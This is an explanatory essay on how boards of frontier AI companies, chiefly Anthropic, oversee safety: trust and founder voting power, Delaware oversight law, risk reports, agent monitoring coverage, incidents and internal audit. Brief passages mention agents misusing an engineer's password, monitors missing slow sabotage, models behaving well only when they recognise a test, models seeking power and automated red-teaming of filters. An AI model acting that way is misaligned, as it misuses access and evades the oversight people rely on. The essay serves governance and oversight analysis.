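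A trust can lose its board majority while a seat is empty. Anthropic's trust gained a majority in April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Jay Kreps, another director the trust had chosen, resigned in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that his seat was still empty on 7 October, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under Anthropic's certificate of incorporation at the time, the chief executive could break a tied vote unless he had a conflict of interest.

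Amodei would presumably have had a conflict of interest in a vote on his own dismissal, but he might well have had none in a vote on releasing a model. So for more than four months, the trust's directors could have voted together against a release and still lost to his casting vote. Anthropic should suspend the casting vote whenever one of the trust's seats is empty.

According to loops, Anthropic has to notify the trust before certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, goes further and describes the trust as able to block important company decisions.

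Anthropic's board now has a safety and risk committee too. In October, KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* listed the committee's members as Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Two members is a small number for a company that builds some of the world's most capable models. Unlike OpenAI's SSC, the committee has no publicly known agreement with a state official that lets it halt a release.

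### What the founders control

Anthropic's seven co-founders include Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who is the company's president and chairs the board. The co-founders' Class F share carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose, two of whom are the Amodeis. Any four of the seven co-founders can decide how to use the share (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*).

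The founders' voting majority depends little on how much of Anthropic they own. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder has about 240 million ordinary shares and that a block of 846.8 million shares is about 5% of the company, so the seven founders together own roughly 10%. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave the group with about 2% of the company and the same 50.1% of the vote. Issuing more shares doesn't dilute their voting majority either.

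Public investors can decide a vote only when the founders fail to reach a majority among themselves. The Class F votes then follow the split among Class A shareholders. Class F ends once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. After that, according to KSL, the board will divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which makes a quick takeover harder.

Founder control can help safety. An investor who wants faster growth can't threaten Dario Amodei with a shareholder revolt, and a founder who expects to give away most of his fortune has less reason to try to raise the share price. But founder control leaves the trust as the only body outside management with real power over him. Because the trust controls most board seats, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and can skip some of the usual requirements. It has used this exemption to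 put Daniela Amodei on the committee that nominates directors.

### Who can overrule the trust?

Critics have long suspected that the trust had no real power. In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI companies' safety practices, argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it. Anthropic had not published the details, and Stein-Perlman argued that it had never publicly shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

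Anthropic had disclosed the basic mechanism itself. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes a supermajority of shareholders as a safeguard against the trustees. The required supermajority would rise as the technology became more powerful. The designers called the trust "a kind of modest experiment," and it is reasonable to want a way out of an experiment that goes wrong. But shareholders could use the same safeguard against a trust that was doing its job, and outsiders did not know how large the supermajority had to be.

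In autumn 2026, loops checked the certificate of incorporation and found no provision letting a supermajority of investors terminate the trust, a power Fortune had reported as late as June. Turning the trust's special share into an ordinary one required the trust's own consent as well as supermajorities of several classes of shareholder. Any way to dismantle the trust without its consent therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public. A separate voting agreement was not public either, and loops could not rule out that it limited which directors the trust could choose.

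Anthropic confirmed in its prospectus, where false statements carry legal liability, that the trust can generally elect and remove most of the board. It also disclosed that ordinary investors can't outvote the founders and that Amazon and Google hold mainly non-voting shares. It now looks much less likely that impatient investors would abolish the trust on their own, as some had feared.

The greater danger to the trust's check on the founders now comes from inside the company. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust, but only if the employees, who work for them, take their side. This helps explain Class E, the employees' share class, which Popular AI describes as voting on specified protections.

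Employees might refuse to go along with the chief executive. Many joined Anthropic because of its stated concern for safety, and they may know more about a dangerous model than any trustee does. But they also own shares that would lose value if a dispute stopped an important product. They hear the chief executive's side every week and may never have met a trustee. In November 2023, almost all of OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive against the board. A vote of employees is therefore a good protection against founders who have lost their staff's trust, but it is unlikely to stop a popular founder who is wrong.

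If the trust's directors dismissed Amodei, he would still have a seat on the board and one of the seven votes behind Class F. He could ask the other founders and the employees to overrule the trust. Knowing this, the trustees might do less than they thought was needed. A stronger rule would prevent the founders and employees from overruling the trust for, say, six months after it changed the board or its directors dismissed a chief executive.

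### Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

The founders of Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, can together remove its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Larry Page and Sergey Brin held just over half of Alphabet's votes in 2025 through shares with ten votes each, so they could replace the board if it refused to dismiss him. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, reports to Pichai.

Page and Brin have no special duty to oversee AI safety, though, and most of their wealth is in Alphabet's shares. Brin has also returned to work on the company's AI models. The two founders are better placed than anyone to overrule Pichai, but they might use that power to push him to move faster.

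At Meta, Zuckerberg is chief executive and controlling shareholder, with about 60% of the votes in 2025. Other shareholders can put proposals to the annual meeting, but none can pass without his support. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that Meta resisted activist shareholders on children's safety for years. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve those concerns. The activists had warned about a real problem but could not make Meta act on it.

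SpaceX, which owns xAI, concentrated power in Musk when it sold shares to the public in 2026, as The Jerusalem Post notes. Musk's position resembles Zuckerberg's and is very different from Dario Amodei's. Amodei needs three other founders to control the Class F share, and even then someone else chooses a majority of the board.

Legal settlements have required both Alphabet and Meta to create new board committees. In 2025 Alphabet settled a shareholders' lawsuit about its conduct towards competitors by agreeing to set up a risk and compliance committee and spend $500 million on compliance over ten years. Meta, then called Facebook, set up a privacy committee under a 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. An independent nominating committee had to choose the privacy committee's members, and only a supermajority could remove them.

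Neither committee has AI safety as its main job, but the privacy committee is a useful precedent. The White House accord also calls for independent board committees at Google, Meta and SpaceX. A committee member whom Zuckerberg or Musk can remove at will lacks the most important kind of independence. The government can demand protection from removal, as it already has at Meta.

### The duty of oversight in Delaware law

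Even a board that can't outvote its chief executive has legal duties. OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated in Delaware, where directors must make some effort to find out what is going wrong in the company, and shareholders can sue them if they don't.

The duty takes its name from Caremark, a health-care company that paid about $250 million in the 1990s after an investigation into illegal payments to doctors for referring patients. Its shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice. In 1996 a Delaware judge, William Allen, wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for reporting such problems to them. They would be liable only for a sustained or systematic failure to do so. Allen called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

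Delaware's Supreme Court adopted the test in *Stone v. Ritter* in 2006. Directors breach the duty if they never set up a reporting system, or if they have one and knowingly ignore what it reports. Either failure must be in bad faith, so directors who try to do the job but do it badly do not breach it.

For years almost every such claim failed. Then in 2019 the same court decided *Marchand v. Barnhill*, about the ice cream maker Blue Bell. Listeria from its factories had killed three people. Tests had repeatedly found the bacteria and managers knew, but the board's minutes showed no regular discussion of food safety. The board had no food safety committee, no schedule for reviewing food safety and no rule that managers must report problems.

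Blue Bell's directors argued that the company followed food safety regulations and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations. The court found this insufficient because food safety is "mission critical" for a company that makes only ice cream, and the board must make its own effort to monitor it. The court let the case continue, and the parties later settled for $60 million.

In 2021 a Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft killed 346 people. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and didn't regularly discuss it. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

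An AI company's directors would have trouble denying that safety is mission critical. KSL cites Anthropic's own statement that its technology could cure cancer or kill up to 8 billion people. A board that received no regular reports on dangerous capabilities would closely resemble Blue Bell's.

### Why the duty is hard to enforce

Shareholders who bring such a claim usually sue on the company's behalf, so any money goes to the company rather than to the people it harmed. They must first show why the board couldn't fairly decide whether to sue. They must also give specific facts about what the directors knew before they can question anyone under oath. Most of those facts come from board minutes and similar papers, which shareholders can ask to inspect. Delaware narrowed that right in 2025.

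Courts also treat breaking the law differently from taking a bad risk. In 2009 a Delaware judge dismissed most of a claim against the directors of Citigroup, who had missed warnings about the bank's exposure to risky mortgages. The judge didn't want courts to punish directors for business decisions that turned out badly. If an AI company broke no law but its model caused a disaster, the directors could say that releasing the model was a business decision that turned out badly.

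New AI laws weaken this defence. A Californian law passed in 2025 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A director who knows that managers are ignoring the framework therefore knows that the company is breaking the law. A breach is easier to prove if the framework is precise, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the wording vague.

The duty also depends more on the form of oversight than on its quality. A board with a safety committee, regular meetings and full minutes has a strong defence against the claim that it never set up a reporting system, even if its members understand little of the optimistic summaries they receive each month. A shareholder would instead have to prove that the directors saw clear warnings and deliberately ignored them. *Marchand* therefore gives AI companies a good reason to create a safety committee, but not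 to appoint an expert like Christiano to it.

Executives also have a version of the duty. In a 2023 case involving McDonald's, a Delaware judge held that officers must look for serious problems in their own areas and report them upwards. At Anthropic, this would probably cover the Responsible Scaling Officer as well as Amodei. An officer who saw a bad test result and kept it from the directors could be liable even if the directors had done nothing wrong.

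A chief executive who controls the shareholder vote can still be sued over poor oversight. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg and other current and former Meta directors settled a claim about their oversight of users' privacy for $190 million, shortly after the trial began. But the settlement came seven years after the events in dispute became public in 2018, and a lawsuit that slow can't stop an imminent model release.

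Few people can enforce a public benefit corporation's balancing duty. In Delaware, only shareholders with at least 2% of the company can sue over it. If the company is listed, $2 million of shares is enough when that is less than 2%. At Anthropic's expected value of $1.5 trillion, 2% would be $30 billion, so its listing let many more investors sue by lowering the threshold to $2 million. People whom a model might harm still can't sue unless they own enough shares.

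SpaceX's directors have less to fear from Delaware's courts because Musk moved the company's incorporation to Texas in 2024, after a Delaware judge cancelled his pay package at Tesla. Texas now lets a listed company set a minimum stake, of up to 3%, that shareholders must own before they can sue on its behalf.

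## What must a board see to judge whether safety is improving?

Directors can tell whether safety is improving only if they agree on a limit for each serious risk in advance and see at every meeting how close the company is to it. A chart of test scores doesn't show this, and neither does a list of finished safety projects, because a company can finish every project while its models become dangerous faster than its safeguards improve.

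A useful report could fit on one page. The example below is for a hypothetical company whose engineers use AI agents, models that carry out long computer tasks on their own. Each task is one run, and a separate system monitors runs for harmful behaviour.

| What directors should see | Example |
|---|---|
| Agreed limit | Less than a 1% chance a year that an agent causes $500 million of damage, which managers estimate allows 4,000 unmonitored runs a week |
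| Risk indicator | 100,000 runs a week, up from 10,000 |
| Safeguard indicator | Monitoring covers 90% of runs, up from 60%; the limit requires 96% |
| Incidents | An agent used an engineer's password for nine days before anyone noticed |
| Overdue fixes | Monitoring for the chip design team is six weeks late; the head of infrastructure is responsible |
| Dissenting views | Two of five reviewers think the monitor would miss slow sabotage |
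| Decision requested | Cap runs at 40,000 a week until monitoring reaches 96%, or accept more risk |

Frontier AI companies don't publish their board papers, so this table shows recommended practice, not what any board receives. The last row is easy to leave out, but if managers ask directors only to "note" a report, nobody has to choose between the launch schedule and the limit.

Campos and colleagues also want each company to keep a risk register, an up-to-date record of every known risk. For each risk, staff would record who is responsible, how large it is before and after safeguards, what they plan to do about it, and by when. Directors don't need to read the whole register at every meeting, but they should be able to open it, because otherwise managers decide which risks directors see.

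A director should also look for risks that a company's risk report doesn't rate. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 had no chapter or rating for hacking because the company's policy has no threshold for it, so a director who checked only the ratings would have missed it. Yet hacking led to more of the changes in that report than anything else, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

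### Setting a limit and measuring against it

Campos and colleagues call the agreed limit a risk tolerance. They prefer companies to express it as a probability and a severity over a period, such as a 1% chance a year of $500 million in damage. If the damage can't be sensibly quantified, a company can describe the event and limit only its probability. One of their examples is a limit of 10% a year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

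They think regulators should set these limits. Until regulators do, a company that sets no limit still accepts some level of risk through the safeguards it chooses, but nobody can see what it is. The board should approve the limit, because managers who set their own can raise it whenever they are about to exceed it.

Nobody can directly measure the yearly chance of a catastrophe, so a company needs indirect measures. Key risk indicators, such as a model's score on a hacking test or the number of criminals using AI, measure how dangerous the model or its surroundings have become. Key control indicators, such as the share of attempts to bypass safeguards that succeed, measure how well the safeguards work. The company sets thresholds in pairs, so that when a risk indicator reaches a certain level, the control indicator must meet a matching threshold.

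Suppose the company's limit is a 1% chance a year of a catastrophic cyberattack using its model, and experts put the risk without safeguards at 4%. The safeguards then have to prevent at least 75% of that risk. If the next model would raise the risk without safeguards to 10%, they have to prevent at least 90%. If the best available safeguards can prevent only 80%, the company has to keep the risk without safeguards to 5% or less by limiting the model's capabilities.

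Campos and colleagues think developers are often in this last position, because few safeguards exist against the most serious risks. They want a company that can't reach the required level of control to stop development until it can.

Converting a test score into a probability is the hard part. Campos and colleagues suggest a Delphi survey, in which experts make estimates separately, see the group's answers and revise their own. For example, the experts might decide which hacking tasks a model would have to complete to add ten percentage points to a criminal group's chance of getting malicious software into a large company. Those tasks then become the test, so a director can understand what it means for a model to pass.

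Such estimates will be rough, and Campos and colleagues acknowledge that linking capabilities to risk this way is still difficult. A manager who wants to launch could also pick optimistic assumptions and give the board a reassuring 0.7%. Directors should ask for a range, the names of the people who made the estimate, and the assumption that affects the estimate most. Even a rough number is much more useful than a word like "low", because directors can see when it doubles.

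Indicators can also stop being informative. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August, Anthropic said it was less confident than before in its assessment of Model 2, an unreleased model, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. If every new model passes a test, a chart of the results will look stable even if the models are changing. Managers should tell the board when a test can no longer register changes and what they will use instead.

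What a board concludes can also depend on which indicator it sees. Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi, 2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of its predecessor, Mythos 5, on Anthropic's general capability index, or about a month's progress. On a measure of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. A board worried about automated research would learn much more from the second comparison.

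Thresholds can also change. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" an attacker. It now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic accepts that its models may significantly help relevant attackers but says they don't meet the new threshold. The new wording may well be better, but directors should see each result against both thresholds for at least a year so they can tell whether the model or the definition changed.

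### Why 90% monitoring can be worse than 60%

The company in the table now monitors 90% of its agents' runs, up from 60%. Over the same period, the number of runs grew from 10,000 to 100,000 a week, so the number of unmonitored runs rose from 4,000 to 10,000 a week.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a week | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Share monitored | 60% | 90% |
| Monitored runs | 6,000 | 90,000 |
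| Unmonitored runs | 4,000 | 10,000 |

Each week, 10,000 runs now go unmonitored, up from 4,000. To hold that number at 4,000, the company would have to monitor 96% of runs. When use grows tenfold, the unmonitored share has to fall to a tenth of its earlier level to keep the number of unmonitored runs from rising.

A monitor also misses some of the harmful runs it covers. Suppose it catches 80% of them, and one run in 1,000 is harmful. When there were 10,000 runs a week, 10 were harmful and about five went unnoticed. Now there are 100,000, so 100 are harmful and 28 go unnoticed, even though the monitor covers a larger share of runs. Directors therefore need to know what share of the harmful runs it covers the monitor catches, as well as how much it covers. Staff can measure this by planting harmful runs and counting how many it catches.

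The board should see both the risk per run and the total risk across all runs. The chance that a given run does unnoticed harm has fallen from about 5 in 10,000 to about 3 in 10,000, so managers could fairly say that each run has become safer. The per-run figure is the right one for comparing safeguards, and aviation regulators also measure accidents against hours flown. But if a single run could cause an irreversible disaster, the company's total risk also depends on how many runs there are.

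The board should also ask which agent runs are unmonitored, because fifty unmonitored agents that can change how the next model is trained may matter more than ten thousand that tidy spreadsheets.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that after its models misbehaved during tests, the company extended offline monitoring, which checks records of what agents have done, to "most other forms" of its internal use of frontier agents. That is an improvement, but "most" could mean 55% or 99%, and without the number of runs, nobody could work out how much activity is still unmonitored.

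### Incidents, overdue fixes and disagreement

A safeguard can look perfect when its failures aren't recorded. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms, where outside contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. According to The Next Web, a setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging.

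Any figure Anthropic calculated from its logs would have left out these conversations, yet managers could have truthfully told the board that the filters covered all recorded traffic. To catch such a gap, someone has to count the traffic independently, for instance from billing records, and compare the totals. Directors can at least ask where the total came from.

Anthropic later used another model to search the conversations. The model flagged 1,197 of them, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still concluded that it was now more likely to have similar problems it didn't know about, The Next Web reports. It also raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". A board that follows such ratings needs these corrections, or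 it will compare new ratings with old ones that the company no longer believes.

How quickly a company responds to an incident can also be misleading. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that contractors were using models they shouldn't have had access to, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the access had been open for several weeks. Directors should see how long each problem lasted before anyone found it, and who found it. If most warnings come from outside, the company's own detection isn't working well.

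For overdue fixes, the report should give the original deadline alongside the current one. Otherwise, a fix that was due in March and that managers have postponed three times will appear on schedule in November. The report should also name one person responsible for each fix, explain the delay and estimate the risk until the fix is finished.

Disagreement is harder to report because managers usually try to settle it before a board meeting. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", and The Next Web reports that senior people had argued on both sides. A director who saw only the final rating would not know how close the decision was. The best protection is to let dissenters write their own paragraph for the board, since managers tend to make objections sound weaker when they summarise them.

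The August report did include some criticism. Anthropic gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and had it check whether the draft was misleading. The review included criticisms that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports" and that Anthropic had fully redacted an important incident. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but did not revise the report to address them more fully. An AI review takes little enough effort to do every time, but it shouldn't replace human dissent, particularly when a Claude model is judging the risks of Claude models.

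Directors should get at least as much evidence as outside reviewers do. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists material the public couldn't see, including an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring whether AI research was speeding up, and details of a survey of how staff used the models. Survey answers are subjective, but they become more useful as the formal tests stop working.

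### Anthropic grades its own goals

Anthropic also publishes safety goals with target dates in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which began in February 2026 and covers security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Anthropic's policy describes the goals as "ambitious, yet achievable" and says they are not hard commitments. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, also calls them non-binding. Anthropic introduced the goals in the same policy revision that dropped its promise to pause.

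Anthropic (2026) hopes that public deadlines will create pressure inside the company for departments to work together, as many of its goals require. All full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive an unredacted version of the goals. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) keeps the original wording and dates, so outsiders can compare what the company planned with what it did.

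| Goal | First target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Anthropic logged it as met on 2 April |
| Report on keeping customer data for safety checks | 1 April 2026 | Met on 29 March; Anthropic set no follow-up goal |
| List what a highly secure, isolated research environment would need | 15 May 2026 | Anthropic moved the date to 30 September, then marked it complete |
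| Build a prototype that traces outputs to a particular model | 30 September 2026 | Met |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Anthropic logged it as met on 8 July |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly met; Anthropic retired it on 19 October |
| Find ways past its safeguards better than paid outsiders do | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October 2026 |

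Anthropic graded all of these itself and has not marked any as missed. Two of the grades are generous. Anthropic marked the isolated environment as complete, though it said it had only "broadly achieved" the substance of the goal. It had built prototypes and listed the necessary controls, but had not focused on the physical security in the original plan. It had postponed the deadline in May so that staff could do more basic security work, which it thought would reduce risk more. That may have been the right choice, but a board should still record it as a missed date with a good reason.

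The goal concerning Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave, is a more serious case. Anthropic had promised to thoroughly test its arguments that the models follow the constitution, for example by checking whether its assessments could detect models that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. It did some of this testing, but less than it had intended. It also stopped routinely running a new check on its training data because the check had found nothing that existing reviews had missed.

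This could mean that the data was clean, or that the new check was no better than the old ones at finding problems. To find out which, a director could ask staff to plant bad examples in the data and see whether the check finds them.

The goal of beating paid outsiders had the clearest measure. Anthropic already paid members of the public to find ways past its biological weapons filters, and wanted an automated system that did better. The system beat the best human attempt in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took one or two days, while the human contests had taken weeks or months.

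But the result should also worry a director. If Anthropic's system can outdo the best human attackers in two days, a well-funded adversary might build something similar. Anthropic met its goal of getting better at finding weaknesses. To judge whether the models became safer, the board would need to know how many of those weaknesses Anthropic fixed and how well the system did against the improved filters.

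Most of the other early goals also measured work, such as starting a project or writing a report. That is natural for a new programme, but the board should want more of the later goals to state how much a risk must fall. The board should also decide the final grades, or assign that decision to someone who didn't set the goals. Anthropic already promises to discuss changed and missed goals in its Risk Reports, which go to the board. A director could compare that discussion with the goals' original wording in ten minutes.

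By 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to be moving towards "eyes on everything", with central records of all its critical AI development and AI systems that search those records for threats from people and models. Directors should decide before then what counts as critical. Otherwise, managers could meet the goal by classing any work they haven't covered as not critical.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX don't appear to publish a comparable list of dated goals with grades. In July 2023, OpenAI did give itself four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people, but it set no public milestones, so directors had little to check along the way. It promised the work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, and dissolved the team responsible less than a year later.

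The White House accord's deadlines will show whether companies have hired auditors and set standards, but not whether their models are becoming safer.

### How concerns reach directors without passing through managers

Even a well-designed report comes from managers, so directors need another source. Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, anonymously if they wish. The company must tell the board about these reports every quarter, including those it couldn't substantiate. It must promptly tell the board about any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. Anthropic also promises to protect whistleblowers from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public.

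In March 2026 Anthropic published a revised version of the reporting policy, which added channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. The informal route could be the most useful part, because an engineer who notices that a filter is off may not know whether anyone has broken a rule and may be unwilling to accuse a colleague to find out.

However, AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, points out that the channel covers breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, not all misconduct. An employee could think a new model is far too good at breaking into computers and still have no breach to report.

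OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets any employee report a suspected violation through the company's Raising Concerns Policy, which it published in 2024. OpenAI promises to investigate such reports and correct any problems it confirms. It also has an anonymous hotline. But unlike Anthropic's policy, the framework includes no promise to tell directors about the reports.

California's law on safety frameworks, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and fills part of this gap. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must give certain employees an anonymous way to report violations of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The developer must give the person who made the report monthly updates. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any officer or director whom a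 report accuses of wrongdoing.

SB 53 therefore covers the employee worried about hacking, if the danger is large enough. It also gives directors the reports themselves, whereas a company's own policy might give them only a summary. But the law covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who learned about a hidden test result would probably not qualify, and neither would contractors like those on Anthropic's feedback platforms, even though some of them might have been the first to notice that the filters were off.

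Quarterly reports can also come too late. OpenAI's Astra went from first warning to release in less than four weeks. If an engineer had reported a flaw in the safeguards during those weeks, the company could have waited until customers had the model to tell the board and still met the quarterly deadline. A better rule would require any report of serious danger to reach the chair of the board's safety committee within two days, even if managers were still investigating it. The chair would receive some false alarms, but reading them would take very little time, and one real warning could prevent serious harm.

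Directors should be careful in interpreting the number of concerns that staff report, because zero could mean that nothing is wrong or that staff are afraid to speak. Three dismissed researchers alleged that their former colleagues at OpenAI were afraid to speak. An anonymous staff survey can help directors tell the difference, as can regular meetings with the people who test the models, without the chief executive present.

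### What directors are known to have received

In September 2024, OpenAI announced that its Safety and Security Committee had examined the safety assessment of the o1 model. It didn't publish the assessment the committee saw or say whether any member objected.

Anthropic has made more detailed promises about what its board and trust should receive. But those promises don't show what anyone asked about the 133 million unfiltered exchanges, or whether the board heard about the exchanges before the public did. The trust had not requested an outside review of the August report when Anthropic published it.

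There appears to be no detailed public account of a board discussion about the safety of a particular frontier model at Google, Meta or SpaceX. The directors may have had excellent briefings, or they may have been as poorly informed as some of OpenAI's directors felt in 2023. Companies could help outsiders judge, without revealing any secrets, by publishing the dates on which directors discussed safety, the risks they covered and how often they asked managers to change a plan.

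## Who checks what management tells the board?

Internal and external auditors can both check what managers tell directors. Internal auditors are employees but report to the board, while external auditors work for an outside firm. The six companies that signed the White House accord have promised to form an internal audit team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. There is still no agreed standard for what auditors should check or who is competent to do it.

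### What internal auditors could find

Schuett argues that internal auditors would find weaknesses in how a company manages risk, give the board a more accurate picture, and offer worried employees someone to talk to. Schuett goes into the most detail about tests for dangerous capabilities, which can mislead directors in several ways.

| Problem with the tests | What auditors could do |
|---|---|
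| Staff never tested for some dangerous ability | Examine how staff choose tests, and ask industry groups what other developers test for |
| Laboratory results don't match real use | Use early results to predict later ones, and see how often the predictions fail |
| The people running the tests also build the model and want to release it | Sit in on discussions of the results and challenge generous interpretations |
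| The model behaves well only because it recognises a test | Test how able and willing the model is to deceive |

The least familiar of these ideas is to have auditors predict test results. If they can forecast a model's next ten results fairly well from its first ten, the tests probably measure something stable. Otherwise, executives shouldn't rely on the tests to predict how the model will behave with millions of customers.

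Auditors could also check security. Schuett cites a RAND report suggesting that frontier developers could not defend themselves against advanced attackers. An audit team could hire outside testers to try to break in, then tell the board how far the testers got. A director would learn more from that than from a list of the company's security products.

Schuett argues for letting whistleblowers report to internal auditors, using the example of an engineer who thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power. The research lead wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The engineer could go to the internal auditors, who don't work for the research lead and could tell the board. Because the auditors are employees, the engineer wouldn't have to reveal dangerous technical details to anyone outside the company. Schuett concedes that internal auditors don't usually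 do this job. Having them do it would be particularly useful at OpenAI, whose Preparedness Framework doesn't promise to tell directors about employees' reports.

Schuett finds it hard to say what internal auditors would have changed in the obvious test case, the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023. They might have confirmed or disproved the directors' suspicions about Altman, but they could not have stopped the staff from siding with him.

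### Friction, capture and skill

Audits can delay a model's release. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before it released GPT-4 in 2023. Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of the methods. If the flaws were serious, the board might have ordered an investigation and a second risk assessment, which could have delayed the release by weeks or months. Researchers may also resist auditors who could expose their mistakes, especially if they could be held personally liable.

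Schuett replies that such a delay could be in the company's own interest, because rushed releases are expensive. Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. But investors were reacting to a visible error. If a model made it easier to build a biological weapon and nobody noticed, its developer might not lose any money for years, so self-interest is a poor reason to expect companies to accept the most important delays.

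Even when internal auditors formally report to the board, senior managers often find informal ways to influence them. Schuett describes staying independent as a constant struggle for every audit team. For example, an auditor who hopes to move into a better-paid research job has a reason not to embarrass the head of research. Schuett recommends using outsiders as well, including external auditors and independent teams that attack the company's safeguards. Boards should also decide for themselves whether to hire, promote or dismiss the head of internal audit.

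The shortage of people with the right skills will be the hardest limit to overcome quickly. Few people understand both auditing and frontier AI, and auditors have traditionally concentrated on finance. Schuett suggests training experienced auditors in AI and AI governance experts in auditing, and giving both groups AI tools. There is also no established method for auditing a frontier developer, and any method could soon be out of date.

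A weak audit team could do harm, because directors might relax once they had one. Schuett notes a concern that a company's reputation may depend more on being seen to have an external audit than on the audit's substance. The same could be true of an audit team.

Adding more checkers doesn't always help. If the risk team, the internal auditors and two outside evaluators each send the board a report with its own definition of "high risk", directors may stop reading closely, a problem known as assurance fatigue. They may also miss an issue that none of the reports covers. Schuett gives the example of a board that believes the safety framework works because nobody has told the directors that the company never implemented parts of it. The remedy is for the checkers to use the same terms and thresholds, share their results and, where it makes sense, write a joint report.

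Schuett concludes that the benefits outweigh these limits. That seems right if the team has access, skilled staff and a board that acts on its findings, but doubtful otherwise. Schuett also doesn't trust companies to do this voluntarily and thinks the law will eventually have to require more.

### How to build an audit team

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, by Francesca Gomez and four co-authors, turns Schuett's general case into a set of practical choices.

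The company starts by appointing a head of internal audit, who studies the organisation, identifies its most serious risks and lists everything the team could examine. The head of audit then proposes a plan based on this list, usually for the next 12 months, and the board approves it. Riskier areas get more attention, so auditors might visit the team that guards the model three times as often as the marketing department. Professional standards require a new risk assessment at least once a year, and the guidance recommends reviewing it every quarter.

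The team then has to choose what to check. Gomez and colleagues describe three levels.

| Level | What auditors check | What they could miss | How quickly findings become outdated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether capability tests are accurate and filters block harmful answers | Theft of the model | Quickly, as attackers learn new tricks |
| System | Whether access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response work in practice | How dangerous the model is | More slowly |
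| Governance | Whether the right people make decisions with the right information | Technical failures behind good paperwork | Slowest |

The credit agency Equifax shows why checking governance alone isn't enough. It had risk registers and written procedures for handling incidents, but it left known security flaws unpatched, and attackers exploited them in 2017. An auditor who had read only the procedures might have concluded that Equifax managed its risks well.

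A new team should probably start at the system level, because auditors from other industries already know how to test logs and access controls. Anthropic's biological weapons filters failed at this level when they did not run on about 133 million exchanges with contractors. An auditor could have discovered this without understanding how the model worked.

The next choice is whether the company's own staff, an outside firm, or both do the work. The company's staff know its systems and can safely see confidential material, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but it may also sell consulting to the company, which would have to share sensitive material with it. The British bank Monzo moved from a fully outsourced team in 2018 to a largely in-house one by 2024.

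Gomez and colleagues prefer a permanent head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists. The most sensitive material can then stay with employees. If the company recruits auditors from its own safety teams, they need a waiting period before auditing controls they helped design.

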